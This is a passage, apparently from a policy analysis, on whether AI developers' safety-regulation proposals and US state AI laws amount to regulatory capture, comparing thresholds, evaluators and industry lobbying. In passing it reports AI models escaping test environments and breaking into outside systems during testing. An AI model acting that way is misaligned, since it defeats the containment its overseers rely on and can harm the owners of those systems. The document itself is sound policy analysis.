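Opponents soon argued that such rules would create a cartel. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory, identifying the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved AI vendors from startups and open-source competition. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, called the idea of licensing AI to prevent extinction "massively, colossally dumb". He told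 the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

These critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, Ng runs a fund that creates them, and Meta was giving its Llama models away. Their argument is still stronger than Altman's supporters sometimes acknowledge, because his exemption answers only part of it. The exemption would have spared new startups. But LeCun was worried about open models that become good enough to compete with the leaders, as Kimi K3 did three years later, and a capability threshold would apply to those models just as they became competitive.

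Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licence in September 2023, but Congress never enacted one. President Biden issued an order that October requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as Control Plane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going* recounts. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

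At most, the episode was an attempt at capture, which OpenAI abandoned at an odd time. If it had wanted licensing mainly as protection from rivals, it had more reason to want it in 2025, when open models were much closer to its own, than in 2023. Altman may have adapted to an administration that disliked regulation, but that would be political opportunism rather than a long-term plan to close the market.

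### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic did not ask for binding tests in 2023 because the risks were too poorly understood, and a law written in advance could have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He cites Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy as evidence that a company with a fixed list of requirements is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026.

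Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aeroplanes. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The evaluators could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. On the day the plan came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that it would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

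In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that a legal testing requirement would change little for Anthropic, because it already pays for extensive testing, but would impose heavy new costs on startups, universities and open-source developers. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the tests would be a mandatory standard that raises rivals' costs.

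Yao and Guo worked from Amodei's essay, which mentions only a compute threshold. The detailed proposal that Anthropic (2026) published alongside it adds a second condition. A developer would have to meet both:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

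Neither a university nor the ten-person startup in Miller's version of the same complaint is likely to meet the second condition. The compute condition alone would exempt fewer competitors. On Luong's figures, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceeds it. Most of the exemptions come from the money condition, but it also favours incumbents in one way. A well-funded newcomer may spend $1 billion on research, and so be covered by the law, before it has a product to sell. Few newcomers are that well funded, but those that are pose the most likely threat to Anthropic.

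Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, a report on each significant new model and, at least every six months, a report on their overall risks. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to start engaging an independent evaluator regularly. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would have to protect model weights and training systems against thieves, spies and disloyal employees, and pay for regular attempts to break into their systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the plan, ties the fines to a developer's global revenue, so a large company would pay more than a small one for the same violation.

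Anthropic's detailed proposal is milder than the comparison with the FAA suggests, in that it does not ask for every model to wait for an evaluator's approval. The FAA must certify the design of a new type of airliner before the maker can deliver it. Under Anthropic's plan, an evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report and have access to its most capable models, but the regulator would step in only after a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The regulator could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until the developer had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. This would be less of a barrier than FAA-style certification to a newcomer with one product to launch, but a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone outside the company had judged it.

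Anthropic offers legislators several ways to prevent political favouritism. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. It might also have to rely on listed violations instead of its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. These protections would help Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the company designed the agency to serve Anthropic alone.

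### Who would pay, and who could evaluate

Anthropic leaves partly open who would pay the evaluators. Developers would engage them, but it suggests that the money could come from government or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on a single client. An industry fund's effect on competition would depend on how it divided the cost among developers. Suppose ten developers had to raise $100 million a year. With equal shares, each would pay $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. If they paid in proportion to revenue, each would pay the same percentage. The formula Anthropic supports is therefore relevant to critics who suspect entry-barrier capture.

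Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic also suggests licences for evaluators, disclosure of their funding and shareholdings, and a waiting period before they take certain jobs. It worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluators, and proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random.

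All this assumes that there are enough evaluators, and Anthropic admits that the field is not mature. While evaluators are scarce, the largest developers could book them first, leaving newcomers to wait. Qualified evaluators will often have worked for a leading developer or need its cooperation to study its models. Even without bribes, they could easily come to regard the leaders' methods as the only proper ones. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method would then have to justify it at greater length. Assigning evaluators at random does not address this problem, but a public evaluator with its own staff and published tests might.

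### What an open-weight developer could do

Anthropic's proposal contains no separate rules for open-weight models. Developers of these models could easily meet many of its requirements, such as testing a model, publishing the results and letting an evaluator examine it before they release the weights. OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the weights.

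Anthropic proposes that evaluators judge a model's risk as deployed, including any active safeguards. A closed-model company can refuse dangerous requests, monitor its customers and ban some of them. A user who has downloaded a model's weights can avoid the monitoring and often train the refusals away. An open model could therefore be judged riskier than a closed model with the same abilities. That would be justified if the open model really is more dangerous, but it would also give closed developers an advantage where open models compete with them most strongly.

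An order to restrict a model after its weights are released would be even harder to obey. The developer could stop distributing the weights and close its own service, but it could not delete copies on other people's computers. An agency would therefore probably want more certainty before an open release than before a closed one. One workable compromise would be a staged release, in which the developer first sells access to the model, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. The developer would lose time and some of the outside improvements that make open models attractive.

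The security duties also fit open models badly. A developer could guard the weights against theft before release, but there is no reason to do so once everyone has them. Legislators would have to write exceptions, and Anthropic has not proposed any. The omission could be a way to exclude open competitors, or it could be a gap in a 19-page outline. Whether Anthropic supports or opposes such exceptions once somebody drafts them will be better evidence of its motives.

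### Whether approval concentrated aviation and medicine

Amodei compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, while critics of licensing cite drug approval as a warning. Aviation and medicine have long records, so researchers can check how approval systems affected competition in those industries.

The evidence against approval systems is strongest for medicines. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that new drugs are safe, and a 1962 law also required proof that they work. Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, and he blamed the law. The law was probably not the only cause. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, although the decline was smaller there.

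In *Regulation and Firm Size: FDA Impacts on Innovation* (1990), Thomas later found that the research productivity of small firms collapsed. The largest firms also became somewhat less productive, but weaker competition increased their sales by more than they lost. This is the best evidence from either industry that a safety rule can enrich the firms it regulates, but it doesn't show capture, because drug companies had fought much of the 1962 bill.

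The details of an approval process can matter as much as whether one exists. A 1984 law let makers of generic drugs rely on the original maker's evidence of safety and effectiveness. Generics rose from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine-tenths. For medical devices, Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 34% longer than those that followed, and that small firms were less likely to go first. Approval was faster once the regulator had published clear guidelines. In AI, the leading developers would usually go first and face this longer wait, and newcomers could benefit from the resulting tests and guidelines.

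Until 1978, US airlines needed both safety certification from the FAA and economic permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to compete on interstate routes. Congress then removed the board's control over entry but kept the FAA's certification. Dozens of new airlines started within a few years, which shows that safety certification alone had not kept them out, although many later failed or merged.

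Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, but the economics of aircraft manufacturing would favour a few large firms even without a regulator. Designing an airliner costs billions of dollars before the first sale, and the cost of building each aircraft falls as a manufacturer builds more of them. The Canadian company Bombardier got its C Series airliner through certification, then ran into financial trouble and a trade dispute. Boeing asked the US government for tariffs on the aircraft in 2017. The Commerce Department set duties of nearly 300%, but the US International Trade Commission rejected them in January 2018, and Airbus took control of the programme that summer.

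Lighter approval rules encouraged entry into the small aircraft market. In 2004 the FAA let makers of light two-seat aeroplanes declare for themselves that they met an industry standard, and companies brought more than a hundred models to market over the following years. Anthropic's plan already includes a comparable exemption for small AI developers.

Aviation also illustrates the risk of corrosive capture when evaluators are private. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software and that the FAA had supervised the company poorly. Amodei would allow authorised private organisations to carry out evaluations, although Anthropic would at least bar those with a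 financial interest in the developer.

Neither comparison settles how testing would affect AI. Amodei says a drug takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which he wants to speed up, while American proposals for AI involve reviews that take weeks. A patent also lets a successful drug maker recover the cost of the wait, whereas an AI developer may lose its lead within months. The drug evidence shows that heavy testing can hurt small firms, but a short review that covers only large developers would probably do less damage. A critic can fairly reply that drug approval was also faster in its early years, and that Amodei has not explained how an AI agency would avoid becoming slow.

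### What Washington did, and what the companies asked for

The Trump administration moved toward testing in 2026, after its officials had spent months dismissing warnings about AI and national security. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to the announcement of Mythos in April. An executive order of June 2 allowed the government to review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Companies could choose whether to take part.

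Ten days later the Commerce Department used another power, an export-control directive, to stop foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's Yao and Guo explain that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and that the company could not separate them from other users. Anthropic therefore switched the models off worldwide. It replied that the government was worried about a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other models, including one of OpenAI's, had the same capability. The government separately asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved partners. The directive came two days after Anthropic published a plan for fair and predictable rules, and a company that controlled its regulator is unlikely to have been treated this way.

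In August, the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it did not publish the document. Gioino cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, though a White House official said that "many more" companies had taken part. Three leading developers thus had a chance to shape the rules for their own industry in private. Carpenter and Moss's approach would require comparing the draft with the final text to see whose changes survived, which outsiders cannot do because the text is secret. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, asked the administration which standards it used, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Warner's office, describes the government's standards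 as opaque.

OpenAI had set out its own plan in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) asked Congress to require the most capable models to undergo evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Altman urged lawmakers in Washington that week to reject approval requirements and fund testing instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the plan appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House, while policymakers in Washington were looking for a federal approach.

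The two companies' requests differ most on the points that matter for a charge of capture:

| | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI before release, plus periodic outside assessments | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency |
| Power to block | No | Yes, with limits on the agency |
| If the government is slow | The developer may release | No waiting period for each model |
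| State laws on the same risks | Federal law should override them | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |

OpenAI's version would be a weak barrier to entry, since a newcomer would never have to wait past the deadline. It more closely resembles corrosive capture, because it would replace state laws with a federal test that cannot block a release. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because it wanted the state requirements written into federal law, and a new agency with too few experts could hold up safe models for months. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to stop using frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation. This could hurt competitors, since an open-weight developer without the money or the American contacts to arrange an evaluation would lose those agencies as customers.

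In September OpenAI asked for more when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI also backed a House bill requiring such audits for large frontier developers. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) offers two possible reasons for the timing. Models from OpenAI and other developers had broken into outside systems during tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Clear federal rules might reassure investors, a commercial motive unrelated to excluding rivals.

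Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups who feared that the industry would end up policing itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). If both companies wanted a federal law mainly to keep newcomers out, they would have had good reason to support the same one. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

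On the day AI executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that a federal law also had to address the patchwork of state laws. Josh Hawley, another Republican, called for mandatory testing in an article published the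 same day.

Warner's 45-day review would probably burden a new frontier developer more than any other federal proposal. A developer that spends $1 billion a year and has no earlier model to sell would spend about $123 million during the review, far more than the tests themselves are likely to cost. An established rival would wait just as long to release its new model but would keep selling its old one. The newcomer could reduce the loss by giving the board access to the model while finishing the rest of its product. Congress could also let the board clear low-risk models early, which would reduce the advantage to incumbents while keeping the test.

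Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the November 3 elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Without a federal law, American developers' binding safety duties came mainly from the states.

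## Size thresholds in state AI safety laws

The critics' second premise is that a safety rule costs rivals more than it costs the firm asking for it. This is easiest to check in state laws, because each law defines the companies it covers. The first of the four most important bills was SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state amended it in 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

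### What the laws require, and of whom

SB 1047 applied to any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Both thresholds appear in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill also covered developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model, or training it further, usually for a particular purpose. Before training began, a developer needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general.

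Under SB 1047, a developer would have faced a fine only if a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill. A court could have ordered the developer to fix a dangerous model before that point. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. Fortune (2024) reported much smaller fines of $50,000 and $100,000, but in the final text those applied to auditors and operators of large computing clusters.

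SB 53 kept the compute threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller ones need to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation of these rules, but only for large developers.

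New York started with a stricter law. According to JD Supra, the first version covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models, whatever its revenue. It exempted universities doing academic research, and it included models made by distillation if the computing power cost more than $5 million. An amendment later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the highest fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

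Illinois used the same template and added an audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, and must publish a summary of the findings, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. They also pay proportional fees to cover the state's costs of running the scheme, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
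|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
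| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

### Three companies under the same laws

Suppose a 12-person startup fine-tunes an open-weight model for use in hospitals. SB 1047 would have covered it only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. SB 53's compute count includes the original training run, so if the open model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the startup's version may also count as a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves, and the startup has used a tiny fraction of it. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright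 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The startup could still suffer indirectly. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules written for the largest models also affect the companies that build on them. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, which would have left the original developer partly responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned cheaply. Meta might have stopped publishing its best models to avoid that responsibility, and the startup would have lost free access to them. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which requires Meta to publish documents but lets it release its weights whenever it likes.

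A new laboratory might have $2 billion in funding, no sales and plans for a $200 million training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on this laboratory, starting before the run. The first version of the RAISE Act would have done the same once the laboratory had trained the model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let it train at the frontier without a safety framework until the year after its revenue passes $500 million. In Illinois it would then have 90 days to hire an auditor. A company like Google could not avoid the rules by putting its research in a small subsidiary, because the parent company's revenue would count too.

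An established developer such as OpenAI must meet every duty in all three states. On paper, the three enacted laws therefore put nearly the whole burden on incumbents, and the critics' second premise does not hold for rivals below the revenue threshold.

These laws could still favor some incumbents over others. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reported too little. Making this mandatory costs the most for a large company that had not been publishing one. This is a mild form of the mandatory standard Salop and Scheffman describe, but the companies it would hurt have more than $500 million in revenue.

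Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of what these laws cost a developer. The nearest official figures are for California's consumer privacy law. In 2019 Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consultancy working for the state's justice department, estimated that complying would initially cost about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That is more than $4,000 per employee in a firm of 12 and $400 in a firm of 5,000. A safety law that covered every AI company would probably also cost small firms more per employee, which is the best argument for a revenue threshold.

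California's highest fine, $1 million, equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), published by the research group Epoch AI, puts that quarter's spending at almost $10 billion.

### Who supported each bill

| Bill | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | AI safety groups, Elon Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
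| SB 53 | Anthropic; the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action | Technology trade groups; OpenAI asked for an alternative way to comply |
| RAISE Act | AI safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic once the governor had negotiated changes | Technology trade groups |
| SB 3444, Illinois (liability shield) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| SB 315, Illinois | OpenAI, Anthropic | Trade groups |
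| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Anthropic, AI safety groups | OpenAI, Google |

Anthropic did not ask for SB 1047, and in July 2024 it offered to support the bill only if the legislature removed a planned state agency and the power to fine developers before any harm occurred. The legislature made both changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as TechYes' *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly* reported. He added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

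Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. He wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked the US Senate to introduce AI licensing.

The response to SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that the leading developers wanted safety laws as entry barriers. The bill would have suited that purpose, because it had no exemption for well-funded newcomers without revenue and it threatened the open-weight models that compete with closed ones. Yet OpenAI and Google opposed it, and Anthropic wanted it weaker. Musk supported it, although it would have fully covered his company xAI, then one of the newest large developers. Meta and the investors acted as their interests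 would predict, but they opposed the bill, so their conduct cannot show that anyone wanted a barrier.

The hypothesis also predicts that incumbents would push for lower thresholds, or at least resist higher ones, but the thresholds moved the other way. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) review of SB 53, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for audits from 2030, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. New York's switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold also freed well-funded newcomers from most of its law. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained, among other things, that the fines in the original RAISE bill could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that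 the bill did not apply to smaller companies.

Corrosive capture fits this record better. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that New York's changes followed pressure from the same industry. There is therefore documentary evidence that the industry acted and that the text changed, which the charge of entry-barrier capture has lacked.

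Some of the changes are easier to justify as serving the public interest than others. A higher revenue threshold spares growing companies, and few qualified auditors were available in 2025 to meet an audit requirement. The cut in New York's fines is harder to defend, because the same amendment limited the most demanding duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which gain the most from lower fines.

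In the spring of 2026, Illinois considered a bill that was more favorable to the industry. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published certain safety documents. OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Gizmodo. If the bill had passed and companies had taken less care as a result, OpenAI's support would have been good evidence of corrosive capture. OpenAI and Anthropic both later backed SB 315, the audit law, whose final wording reflects requests from Anthropic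 and others about auditors' qualifications and protecting confidential information.

### Massachusetts

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had opposite plans for state AI laws. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's plan as a ratchet, in which each state passes a stricter law than the last. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls his company's plan "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws until these amount to a national standard.

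On July 24, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development package that includes AI rules and sent it to negotiations with the House, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported. Illinois requires a yearly check that a company follows the law, rather than an examination of the models themselves.

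Anthropic backed the proposal and paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters, published as MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026). The poll found broad support, though a sponsor that backs a bill is unlikely to publicise a poll that goes against it. OpenAI wrote to the negotiators on August 18 and 19 that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). In early September the negotiators had still not decided whether to keep the AI rules.

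Anthropic's position here is more open to suspicion than its position on SB 1047. It asked for a heavier duty that its two main rivals did not want, and it already pays for extensive testing, so the extra cost may be smaller for Anthropic than for them. It also sells itself as the careful supplier, and regular outside evaluations would help it advertise that. But Anthropic would have to meet the same duty, Google can afford evaluators at least as easily, and the rule would not apply to startups. If this is an attempt to raise rivals' costs, it targets two of the richest AI developers, and three evaluations a year would be very unlikely to drive them out of business.

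OpenAI's request can also be read in two ways. The company may want a weak standard, or it may only want a single standard, which is cheaper to follow than several. But Illinois's standard is the weaker of the two available, and OpenAI had supported the liability shield only months earlier.

### How thresholds age

Legislators set the threshold at 10^26 operations when few models, if any, had used that many. A fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways.

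Newcomers may reach the threshold of 10^26 operations as computing power gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the price falls by 30% a year, the same run costs $97 million a year later and $68 million the year after that. SB 1047 also required a cost above $100 million, so it would no longer have covered a developer making this run after one year. SB 53 has no cost test, so it could cover more developers as the price falls.

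Training larger models also brings developers closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations. The computation used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, a developer starting from the 1.5 × 10^25 operations of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would cross the threshold in about 16 months. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times the threshold. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would have crossed 10^26 by the end of 2028. The revenue test limits the effect on small companies, which have only the light duties if they cross the threshold.

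Leading developers can also drop below the threshold by training more efficiently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on X, the figures include the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A commenter on the post, Vladimir Nesov, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

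If they do, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, because one such model is enough. But most of SB 53's duties apply to frontier *models*. A developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, and only new or substantially modified frontier models need a transparency report. Read literally, the act lets Anthropic release a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without a report, even if that model is more capable than a competitor's model trained with twice as many. Anthropic can keep publishing reports voluntarily, but then the law adds little.

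Distilled models create a further gap, because SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and fine-tune a model but does not mention what another model used to produce its training data. A developer could therefore spend heavily on a large internal model, use its outputs to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold, and sell the smaller one. New York's original test for distilled models would have caught many such cases, but the amended definition covers only models above 10^26 operations.

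A threshold that misses efficient leading developers can also be unfair to newcomers. A new, less experienced laboratory may need 2 × 10^26 operations to match a model that Anthropic trained with half as many or fewer. The laboratory would have to file a report on its model with California, while Anthropic would not. Nobody designed the law to do this, and the harm is small because the duties are light. It could become a barrier to entry if legislators required audits or approval above the same threshold.

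Legislators could lower the threshold. Anthropic proposed 10^25 in its federal plan in June, which would probably bring most of its own models back under the rules. That counts against the idea that it wanted a law it could avoid. Legislators could instead regulate companies by their total spending on computing power, since a company that spends $10 billion in three months is at the frontier however little computing power any single model used. They could also use test results, which are closer to what people worry about, but a developer would then not know before training whether the rules applied. SB 53 directs the state to prefer definitions that developers can apply in advance.

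California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions in the state's AI safety law by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult with compute thresholds. Our World in Data notes that about half of the models Epoch AI lists as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

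### Whether exemptions shrink later

Many startups and their investors opposed SB 1047 although it exempted them, partly because they feared the state would lower the thresholds once the law existed. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, replied that a developer below the $100 million threshold could not come under the law unless the legislature passed another one. He was right about that threshold, which was written into the bill, but a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations starting in 2027.

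So far, California and New York have both enacted laws that exempt more companies than their first drafts did. Changing SB 53's definitions requires a vote of the legislature. Other states have proposed lower limits. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spends $100 million a year on AI and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer outside California's law could fall under a rule like that. SB 53's revenue threshold will also shrink in real terms, because the act does not adjust it for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's dollars.

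The critics' fear looked more reasonable after November 18, 2026, when Newsom's office published recommendations for stricter rules. They include state standards that "all AI companies must follow", independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators took "all" literally, the 12-person startup would need independent tests for its hospital model. The legislature had already acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

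A narrower exemption would be regulatory capture only if incumbents had pushed for the change against the public interest. The governor's office instead cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The four expert advisers it names are two university professors, a former White House science official and a former technology executive. It does not describe any of them as working for a frontier developer.

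## Export controls on AI chips

Chip controls hold back Chinese developers and require nothing of American developers, while state safety laws put most of their burden on the leading American developers. Of the measures in this dispute, chip controls most plainly help the companies that ask for them. Anthropic has been their most persistent advocate among developers.

### Performance limits and the H20

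The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It tightened the rules a year later to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

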